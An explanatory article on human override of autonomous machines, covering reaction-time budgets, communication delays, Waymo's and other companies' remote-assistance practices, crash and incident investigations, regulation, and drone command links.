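# Human override of autonomous vehicles and drones, and its limits in deep space and the deep sea

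## What is a human override, and how quickly must it act?

A human override is a person's intervention that stops, changes or replaces what an autonomous machine is doing. People override self-driving cars, drones, spacecraft and underwater robots, sometimes from a seat inside the machine and often from a control room far away. An override prevents harm only if the person is warned, decides what to do and gets a command to the machine in time. On a city street, the person may have about a second. A radio signal to Mars can take 22 minutes, so a spacecraft there has to handle any emergency that unfolds faster than that on its own.

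A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how little time there can be for a human override. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of cars near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the queued cars and crossed quickly between the front of that car and a stopped SUV. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the Waymo car braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, intervened only after the collision, first calling 911 and later giving the car directions to the kerb.

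A human could hardly have intervened before the collision. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph under hard braking of 7 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds, so the braking probably lasted less than a second. Waymo also estimates, from its own peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That estimate assumes the same 17 mph approach, though a careful driver might have been going slower beside a school at drop-off time. But if the estimate is roughly right, someone at the wheel would have slowed by only 3 mph before impact, and someone intervening from Michigan would have had the same reaction time plus the network delay.

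### Ways to intervene

The simplest override is an emergency stop, a single command to stop. Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars lets a remote "technical supervisor" deactivate the vehicle this way, or authorise manoeuvres that it proposes. Some controls that look like emergency stops switch off the automation without stopping the vehicle. Uber's 2018 test cars had a red knob on the centre console that, when pushed down, switched off the automated driving system and left the person in the seat to drive. According to the NTSB, this disengaged the automation in the same way as touching the brake or steering wheel.

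In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a distant person steers, brakes or flies the machine directly and continuously. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed. In remote assistance, which the Michigan employee provided, the distant person only answers questions or suggests a course, and the machine keeps control of its own motion.

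*Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) traces the definitions of remote assistance and remote driving to SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation most of the industry uses. Under the SAE definition, remote assistance has no real-time requirement. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. It counts someone who only watches the road as a remote driver if they are watching in order to step in at once. So a fleet that employs remote assistants but no remote drivers has, by definition, no remote staff whose job is to prevent an imminent crash.

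Supervisory control is the broader arrangement in which a person sets goals or sends plans while the machine runs the fast control loops, the continual sensing, comparing and correcting that keep a car in its lane or a drone level. In 1989 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described it as intermittent communication in which the supervisor sends goals, constraints and contingencies and receives reports of progress and difficulty. Most spacecraft work this way. Sheridan complained even then that people used "teleoperation" for both direct driving and supervision, and Bogdoll and colleagues found companies still doing so three decades later. SAE recommends avoiding the term.

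A second set of terms, common in writing on military AI, classifies systems by what the machine does when the person gives no input. A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for approval, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person vetoes it. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, gives the in-the-loop example of a pilot who uses AI to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the attack. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons that depends on the power to override: the robot selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can stop it.

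The two arrangements fail differently when the person responds late. A late approval only causes delay, as long as waiting is safe, but a late veto is useless. Designers of driverless cars therefore try to make waiting safe first. In Nissan's scheme, the car stops itself before it streams sensor data to a human "mobility manager", who draws a path for it. The stable, stopped state that a driverless car seeks when it cannot continue is called its minimal risk condition. A car still moving at 50 km/h cannot safely wait for a person, because doing nothing is itself dangerous.

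### The time budget

An override works if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{to person}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{back}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

An override can prevent harm only if five steps fit within the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the harm. The trouble must be detected, the warning must reach the person, the person must decide and move a hand or foot, the command must travel back, and the machine must respond. The override time budget is the time to harm minus the machine's response time. It is how long after the first sign a command can arrive and still prevent the harm.

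A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead. Without braking, it would reach the pedestrian in 2.2 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs v²/2a, or about 14 m, to stop. The brakes must therefore come on within the first 16 m, which the car covers in 1.2 seconds. Everything from noticing the pedestrian to delivering the command has to happen in that time.

For a hazard at distance D the budget is D/v − v/2a, and it shrinks quickly with speed because v hurts in both terms. At 30 km/h the same 30 m leaves 3 seconds. At 70 km/h it leaves less than 0.2. Above about 74 km/h the budget is negative, and no command can stop the car in time however fast the link. (A late command can still soften the impact, as the braking did in Santa Monica.)

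Braking also takes time to reach full strength. Uber's 2018 software capped automated braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Including this gradual increase in the 50 km/h example reduces the time budget from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

One of those Uber cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and the NTSB reconstructed the timing unusually precisely. The safety operator was in the driver's seat, so there was no network delay. Company rules told her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, it needed about 41 m to stop with the braking the software allowed, including its slow build-up. It therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, which left about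 3.5 seconds after detection to decide to brake. Throughout that time, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, discarding the record of her movement at each change. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

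The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about 1 second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. After looking up, she therefore took about 1 second to start steering, which is most of the 1.2 seconds in the worked example, and about 1.7 seconds to brake, which is longer than the example allows. One distracted person at night is poor evidence about human reaction times in general. Still, she was sitting at the controls, and a remote driver would also have been delayed by two trips through a network.

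The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The timings fit that finding, because by the time the system raised its alarm, no override could have helped. The operator could have intervened in time only if she had seen the hazard herself.

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The same trade-off appears in every kind of machine. *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper on spacecraft and launch vehicles by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, notes that a detection threshold set close to normal behaviour catches more failures but also reports more failures that do not exist. In the paper's engineering version of the inequality, a response must take effect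 before the failure compromises the goal the response protects, counting the delays of detection, diagnosis, decision and response. Meeting this deadline does not help if the command is wrong, and the paper also describes a chain of probabilities in which the sensors must be able to register the failure, and then the detection, the diagnosis, the choice of response and its execution must each succeed. If each of those five steps worked 95% of the time, the whole chain would work 77% of the time.

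### Delay, bandwidth and availability

Long delay, low bandwidth or poor availability in the communication link can each make an override fail. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel, and the round-trip delay is the sum of the two one-way delays, not counting the time a human takes to think. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Availability is whether the link exists when somebody needs it.

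An underwater link can carry a stop command quickly but be too slow to give the operator much information for deciding whether to send it. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-bit stop command takes a tenth of a second to send, plus the sound's travel time, while a 100-kilobyte photograph takes over 13 minutes. For Mars rovers, the problem is infrequent contact. Controllers can reach them through NASA's deep-space antennas only a few times each Martian day, so the wait for the next contact may be much longer than the signal's travel time.

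The table lists typical delays. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the one-way figures for the Moon, Mars, Neptune and Voyager 1. The Jupiter, satellite and sea-water figures come from dividing distance by signal speed, and the road figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

| Link | One-way delay | Round-trip delay | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle over mobile and fixed networks | tens to hundreds of milliseconds | up to several tenths of a second | mostly engineering |
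| Drone through a geostationary satellite | at least 0.24 s | at least 0.48 s | physics for the minimum, engineering for the rest |
| Moon | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | physics |
| Mars | 3 to 22 min | 6 to 44 min | physics |
| Outer planets, from Jupiter at its nearest to Neptune | about 35 min to 4 h 10 min | about 70 min to 8 h 20 min | physics |
| Voyager 1 | 24 h | 48 h | physics |
| Sound through 4 km of sea water | about 2.7 s | about 5.3 s | physics |

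Light in optical fibre covers the roughly 3,200 km from Michigan to Los Angeles in about 16 milliseconds. Nearly all the remaining delay on a road link comes from cameras, video compression, mobile networks and routing, which engineers can improve. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University warned at a 2017 forum that several tens of milliseconds of added delay could decide whether a remotely supervised car stops or leaves the road (National Academy of Engineering, *Autonomy on Land and Sea and in the Air and Space*, 2018). A car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m in 50 milliseconds, so he is right that such a delay can matter in close cases, but the second or so that a person takes to react usually matters far more.

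The delay in the satellite row depends partly on the choice of orbit. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite has to travel about 36,000 km up and then back down. Satellites in low orbit cut the travel time to milliseconds.

Nobody can shorten the delays in the space rows, because radio already travels at the speed of light. ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*, reporting a talk by Jeremy Frank of NASA's Ames Research Center, says that even the Moon's one-way delay is enough to make continuous control from Earth "difficult to impossible". At the far end, Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*.

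Sea water conducts electricity and so blocks the radio waves that people use to control vehicles above ground, which is why the last row concerns sound. Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes only about twice as long to cover 4 km as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon. James Bellingham of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution told the National Academy of Engineering forum that underwater vehicles can close their control loops more slowly because water is so dense. The time to harm is often longer there than on a road, so a few seconds of delay would often be tolerable. Low bandwidth and lost contact are more serious obstacles for an operator at the surface.

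### Fast faults and slow faults

A fault is fast if it does its damage before a warning can reach a person and a command can come back. It is slow if there is also time for the person to think before sending the command. NASA's software engineering handbook gives the example of an early warning of failure in a coolant system, which can leave time for preventive measures. People can often manage this kind of fault remotely.

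Whether an override is fast enough depends on where the machine is. For example, a leak might disable a spacecraft in one hour. Near the Moon, engineers would have almost the whole hour to work on it. At Mars, when the planet is farthest from Earth, signals would take 44 minutes to reach Earth and return, leaving engineers 16 minutes to notice the leak, understand it and choose a command. At Neptune, the first sign of trouble would reach Earth more than three hours after the spacecraft had failed.

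How quickly an override must act also depends on what the machine is doing. Johnson and colleagues stress that the same failure can have different effects in different phases of a mission. In one of their examples, a satellite turns too slowly because a thruster valve has stuck closed, and the remedy is to switch to another set of thrusters. A craft coasting between planets might be able to wait days for that switch, while one descending to a surface might have only seconds. NASA's handbook cites the Mars Polar Lander of 1999, whose descent system failed undetected and could not be recovered. It also cites Apollo 13, whose oxygen tank burst in 1970 before anyone could have intervened. The loss of oxygen and power that followed took hours, which gave the crew and the controllers in Houston time to turn the lunar module into a lifeboat.

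## How do people step in when a driverless car gets into trouble?

A driverless car that cannot work out how to proceed usually requests remote assistance, and a person in an office answers within seconds. Most of the public detail about this practice comes from letters that seven American companies wrote in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Massachusetts senator who was investigating it. Markey was sceptical and each company wanted to reassure him, so the letters describe the practice favourably, but they are detailed enough to follow a session from start to finish.

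### A remote-assistance session

The car starts the process by asking a remote human agent for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, writes that an unusual road closure would make one of Aurora's driverless trucks request help. In an example from Motional, which develops robotaxis (driverless taxis), a car arrives at a pick-up area with unfamiliar traffic controls, stops, and sends the agent a description of the situation and a plan for getting through it. The agent can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin. The agent then approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked stretch instead of waiting for it to clear.

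When the car is about to move, its software then checks the suggestion against its sensors, and the car stays put if something is in the way. In a video linked from Waymo's letter, an agent suggests a route, the car detects a cyclist about to cross it, and the car waits until the road is clear.

Agents at other companies see and do slightly different things. Zoox's agents can hear through the car's microphones and see what the car is about to do. Waymo's agents handle anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and each agent receives only the kinds of request they have passed a test for. A Waymo car may send a request even when it could proceed without help, and it keeps driving while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers.

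If no one answers, the car should reach a minimal risk condition by itself. An Aurora truck would pull off the freeway. A Motional car would come to a controlled stop, or stay stopped, and the company might send somebody to fetch it. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

The reasons driverless cars need help change as their software improves. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and going around things. Motional does not say how the total number of interactions has changed.

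### Advice at Waymo, remote driving at Tesla

Waymo's agents can only advise its cars. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), an executive who is a former US Navy jet pilot rejects the popular comparison with aircraft dispatchers. A dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo agent answers one request, typically in seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for one from another car.

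A more senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States. Its members respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. The employee who called 911 after the Santa Monica collision was doing this kind of work. The team also has the one Waymo tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

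Tesla goes further by letting its agents nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Before the car accepts their commands, its software checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. Tesla says the aim is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

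Even Tesla's remote driving is for recovering a car after it has stopped. A Tesla agent can't take over a car that is about to hit someone at 30 mph, because the car is going far too fast. Remote driving also carries some risk, because a car at 10 mph travels 4.5 m in the second or so a person takes to react.

### What the Senate inquiry found

The main complaint in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, is that all seven companies refused to say how often people intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it said requests per mile had fallen. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that companies count sessions differently and that the numbers could mislead.

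This defence has some merit, because a raw count would exaggerate how much Waymo's cars depend on people if most of their requests resolve themselves. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would avoid the exaggeration, and the companies did not provide it either.

Waymo has too few remote agents to drive its cars for whole journeys, but enough to intervene briefly on every ride. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is 11,760 hours of work a week, for a fleet providing over 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most about 1 minute 45 seconds of an agent's time per ride. The true average is surely lower, since agents spend some of their time waiting and some dealing with collisions.

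The inquiry also collected figures for the one-way delay between car and agent.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can agents drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not given | not given | no |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | no |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | not given | no |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given | no |
| Tesla | not given | not given | yes, up to 10 mph |
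| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | not given | no, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms | no |

Markey's office sees the spread, from 100 ms to 300 ms, as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It is especially critical of Waymo, the only one of the seven companies that uses overseas agents. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one.

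The concern about licences is reasonable, since agents interpret American road signs and signals. The concern about delay is weaker. Using an agent in the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, while Waymo says a complete exchange, including reading and answering the request, takes "a matter of seconds". An extra 0.2 seconds could matter to a remote driver trying to brake, but it matters much less to someone deciding whether a stopped car should go around a delivery van.

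### The case that safety does not depend on the agent

All seven companies broadly argue that a slow agent cannot cause a crash because the car's software does all the driving, including emergency braking, and that the software also guards against mistaken agents by checking every suggestion, so their errors cannot cause a crash. Zoox is the most explicit, writing in its letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the agent had been looking at out-of-date images.

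The first half of the argument is sound as far as it goes, because a 300 ms delay does not make a collision more likely if nobody expects the agent to prevent one. Waymo also reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. However, the cars and agents achieved this record together, so it doesn't show how the cars would have done alone. In 2025, an outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's agents were assisting the cars, not driving them, and that training followed the industry's own guidelines. The audit is useful, but it is mostly evidence about procedure.

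Markey's office argues that a car designed to pull over when it loses contact with its agent must depend on that agent. This seems a little unfair, because pulling over is what makes the dependence tolerable. The better objection is that the dependence is only tolerable if the car recognises that it is in trouble, can tell good advice from bad, and has somewhere safe to wait. Each of these conditions has failed to hold on public roads.

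### The wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's cars began illegally passing stopped school buses in September 2025, and at first the agents were not involved. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It had updated every affected car by 17 November.

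Eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did, but nobody was hurt.

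Here the human agent made things worse. The car had stopped, as the law required, and only had to wait until the bus retracted its stop arms. Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked an American licence or was looking at old images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 ms, and the lights and stop arms were out for much longer than that. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No", and its investigation was still open when it published this account in March.

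The case also shows a limit to the check the companies rely on. A car can test a suggested path against its sensors, which detect a cyclist in the path whatever the agent says. An answer about what something means is much harder to test. The software had presumably sent the question because it could not reliably interpret the signals, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. Waymo could have designed it to keep the car stopped whenever the sensors suggested an active school bus, though some cars would then have waited unnecessarily behind parked buses.

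In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, counts two failed attempts by Waymo to stop its cars from breaking school-bus laws. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when school buses were running, but Waymo refused, and nobody could enforce the request. Koopman estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure, that Waymo's cars broke these laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, five of whom broke them in Austin.

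### The queue in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars there stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and some blocked one another. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the mayor, Daniel Lurie, who called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road after hearing that they were in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening, and tow trucks spent hours clearing cars.

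The cars already had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had adopted when its fleet was small. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.

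Such a queue can build quickly. If 1,000 cars each sent one request at the same moment, and 70 agents, the number Waymo gave two months later, took ten seconds over each, the last car would wait nearly two and a half minutes. By then the first cars would have reached the next dark signal and might be sending another request.

Axios reported a different theory from outside experts, who suspected that the power cut had also brought down the mobile network and disconnected the cars from their agents. In its later explanation, Waymo mentioned only the backlog. The two explanations could apply to different cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may be bad at managing the queue of requests. If cars are blocking one another, some need to move before others can, and a system that treats each request separately will not put them in the right order.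 Smith is speculating about Waymo, based on what he has observed in the wider industry.

Smith's argument about what counts as a safe stop is stronger. Under SAE's levels of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. He argues that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. A late approval is harmless only if waiting is safe, and waiting was not safe for the people who needed those emergency vehicles.

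Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", with less need for human confirmation. That should shorten the queue next time, but the software's decisions will have to be right more often because fewer people will be checking them.

### Why people miss things, answer late or answer wrongly

Psychologists described the underlying problem long before driverless cars existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to supervise the automation and handle whatever the designers could not automate. The supervisor therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies, which had found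 that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

The operator in the Uber car that crashed in Tempe was supposed to watch the automated system and step in if it failed. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in late 2017, a few months before the crash. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

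Remote assistance avoids part of this problem because agents answer requests instead of watching an uneventful road. The companies still worry about fatigue, and they manage it very differently. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks, but the company does not say how long the breaks are.

But an agent who has not been watching doesn't know what has just happened when a session starts. The best evidence on how long people take to catch up comes from drivers inside automated cars, mostly in simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They took longer if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was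 urgent. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds.

Even 2.7 seconds is more than twice the time available in the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h. It also measures only how soon drivers act, and they may act before they properly understand the situation. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering settled. In the plants Bainbridge studied, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A Waymo agent gets a few seconds with one car before moving on to another, possibly in a different city.

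Drivers who are paying full attention can still fail to step in because they trust the car too much. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) were looking at the obstacle but still crashed into it because they expected the car to deal with it. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminded them to watch the road and hold the wheel.

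Nobody has published a comparable experiment on remote-assistance agents, so the extent of over-trust among them is unknown. The conditions for it are certainly present. Someone who approves one sensible plan after another has good reason to expect the next plan to be sensible as well, and an agent under pressure to answer quickly has little time to look for the exception. (Waymo measures its agents by the correctness of their answers and by how long they take.)

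### Police and firefighters at the scene

A police officer standing in front of a driverless car can see the whole situation without network delay, but has no direct control over the car. A human driver responds to a raised hand or a shout, whereas a driverless car has to detect the gesture, recognise that it comes from somebody with authority, and work out what it means.

This weakness showed in California in November 2026. The Highway Patrol sometimes slows a whole freeway with a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. Human drivers who have never seen one generally guess that they should stay behind the police car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo that came up behind a traffic break and tried to pass. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two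 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, which was in effect a physical override.

Around the same time, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that "recurring incursions" into construction zones posed an imminent hazard to public safety. The order covers Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo will keep testing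 on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, who can override the system.

Waymo followed with two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned junctions where somebody was directing traffic by hand, because a car might stop correctly for an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped. Waymo had already corrected this in software when it filed the recall. The second concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting remedy for this problem, so it took the cars off freeways. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, a software update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and the three Burlingame incidents three days later. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

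There is no sign that remote staff caused any of this. In its statement, the DMV blames the vehicles and assigns no role to remote agents. Evidence from similar incidents that spring also points to the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that either gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The report does not mention any advice from an agent.

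It is less clear whether remote staff could have helped. A car that does not recognise a construction zone would not send a request about it, and Waymo's agents watch only cars that have sent one. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars on 18 May, as saying that it sped along the closed lane at 70 mph and that "No one was picking up", apparently referring to his attempts to reach the company. A Waymo representative called after the car had left the freeway and stopped. At 70 mph a car covers over 300 m in ten seconds, so even a prompt answer might have come too late to keep it away from a work crew.

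Waymo evidently thought its agents should be able to do more. Its remedy for the spring incidents included changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and by October they were driving into closed lanes again. Waymo has not said what the new capability was or whether agents used it in the autumn.

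### The rules for remote operators

California has some of the most detailed rules in the United States. Companies that test driverless cars there must keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator, and must train those operators. Nuro says the DMV reviews each of its California-based agents and adds them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has also required companies to keep a telephone line for emergency services and to fit cars with a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter or police officer beside the car can talk to a remote operator. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, so a mayor should no longer need to call a chief executive. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

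None of these powers lets an officer steer or stop the car directly. The officer speaks to a remote operator, who then sends the software advice or an instruction. That may well be quick enough when a car is parked across the entrance to a fire station, but it is too slow when a car is passing a patrol vehicle on the shoulder of a freeway.

Under Germany's 2021 law, the technical supervisor does not drive the car. A separate ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows a person at a control station to drive a car on public roads with nobody at the wheel, in an operating area approved by the authorities. This is a much bigger role than Tesla gives its agents, because the remote driver is responsible for ordinary driving in traffic and must react to hazards in real time.

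The United States has no federal standard for either job. Markey's office found no national limit on delay, no minimum qualification for agents and no required ratio of agents to cars. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements for it. Aurora set its own 12-hour shifts, Waymo chose to use overseas agents, and Tesla set its own 10 mph limit.

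## How do people take control of a drone, and what does it do when the link drops?

A driverless car that loses contact with its remote staff can usually pull over, but a drone has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover while it waits. Operators therefore have to decide before take-off what a drone will do if they lose contact with it.

The command-and-control link carries the operator's commands to the drone and sends back its video, position and condition. Over short distances the link is usually direct radio, which is fast but needs a fairly clear path between the antennas. The US Army's Shadow, a small surveillance drone, flies only within radio range of its control station, according to the government technology magazine GCN (2009).

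Larger drones fly much further away and rely on satellites. According to Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, a command travels from the control station through ground networks, up to a satellite and down to the aircraft, and video returns the same way. The one-way delay ranges from 0.25 seconds, close to the physical minimum, to 1.0 seconds.

### What an operator can override

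How much an operator can override depends on how the drone is controlled. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reviewed military drone accidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One of the drones, the Navy's Pioneer, had three modes. It could follow a programmed route, or the operator could set its speed, height and heading with knobs while the autopilot flew, or fly it with a joystick. The operator could override the flight path by setting a new heading, or override the mode by taking the joystick. Operators of many drones can also break off a landing, or end a flight by stopping the engine.

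An override can be slow even when the link is fast. On the early Predator, a larger Air Force drone, the pilot's flight controls had no effect while the autopilot was on. To switch it off, the pilot had to go through four menus, which took about 7 seconds on average. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, the drone would have flown about 250 m in that time.

A command can also reach the wrong aircraft. In one accident that Williams describes, a Shadow's automatic landing system failed and the aircraft was damaged. The crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's antenna was broken and did not receive it, and the control station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. The same station then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The second aircraft received the pending command, stopped its engine and crashed. If the software had cancelled the command at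 the handover, the second Shadow would probably not have crashed.

Some systems give the operator only a limited time to override them. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reproduces a scale from a military drone programme. At the level called "management by exception", the system acts by itself when a person has too little time to respond. The operator can cancel or redirect its actions only "within defined time lines".

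### Why large drones had two crews

In 2009, a crew at Kandahar in Afghanistan launched and landed Predators and their larger successors, Reapers, by direct radio. Once a drone was in the air, a crew in Nevada took over by satellite and flew the mission. Crews used direct radio for manual take-offs and landings because of the delay over satellite, according to Munguia's Air Force article *SLR*.

If the link delays the picture by 0.25 to 1 second, an aircraft flying at 60 m/s is already 15 to 60 m beyond where the pilot sees it. The pilot's command takes as long again to reach the aircraft. The aircraft therefore travels 30 to 120 m between a gust of wind and the earliest possible correction, plus 60 m for every second the pilot takes to react. This hardly matters at 4,000 m. But on a typical 3-degree approach, the aircraft descends about 3 m every second, so it loses 6 m during a two-second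 round trip, which is too much when it is only 10 m above the runway.

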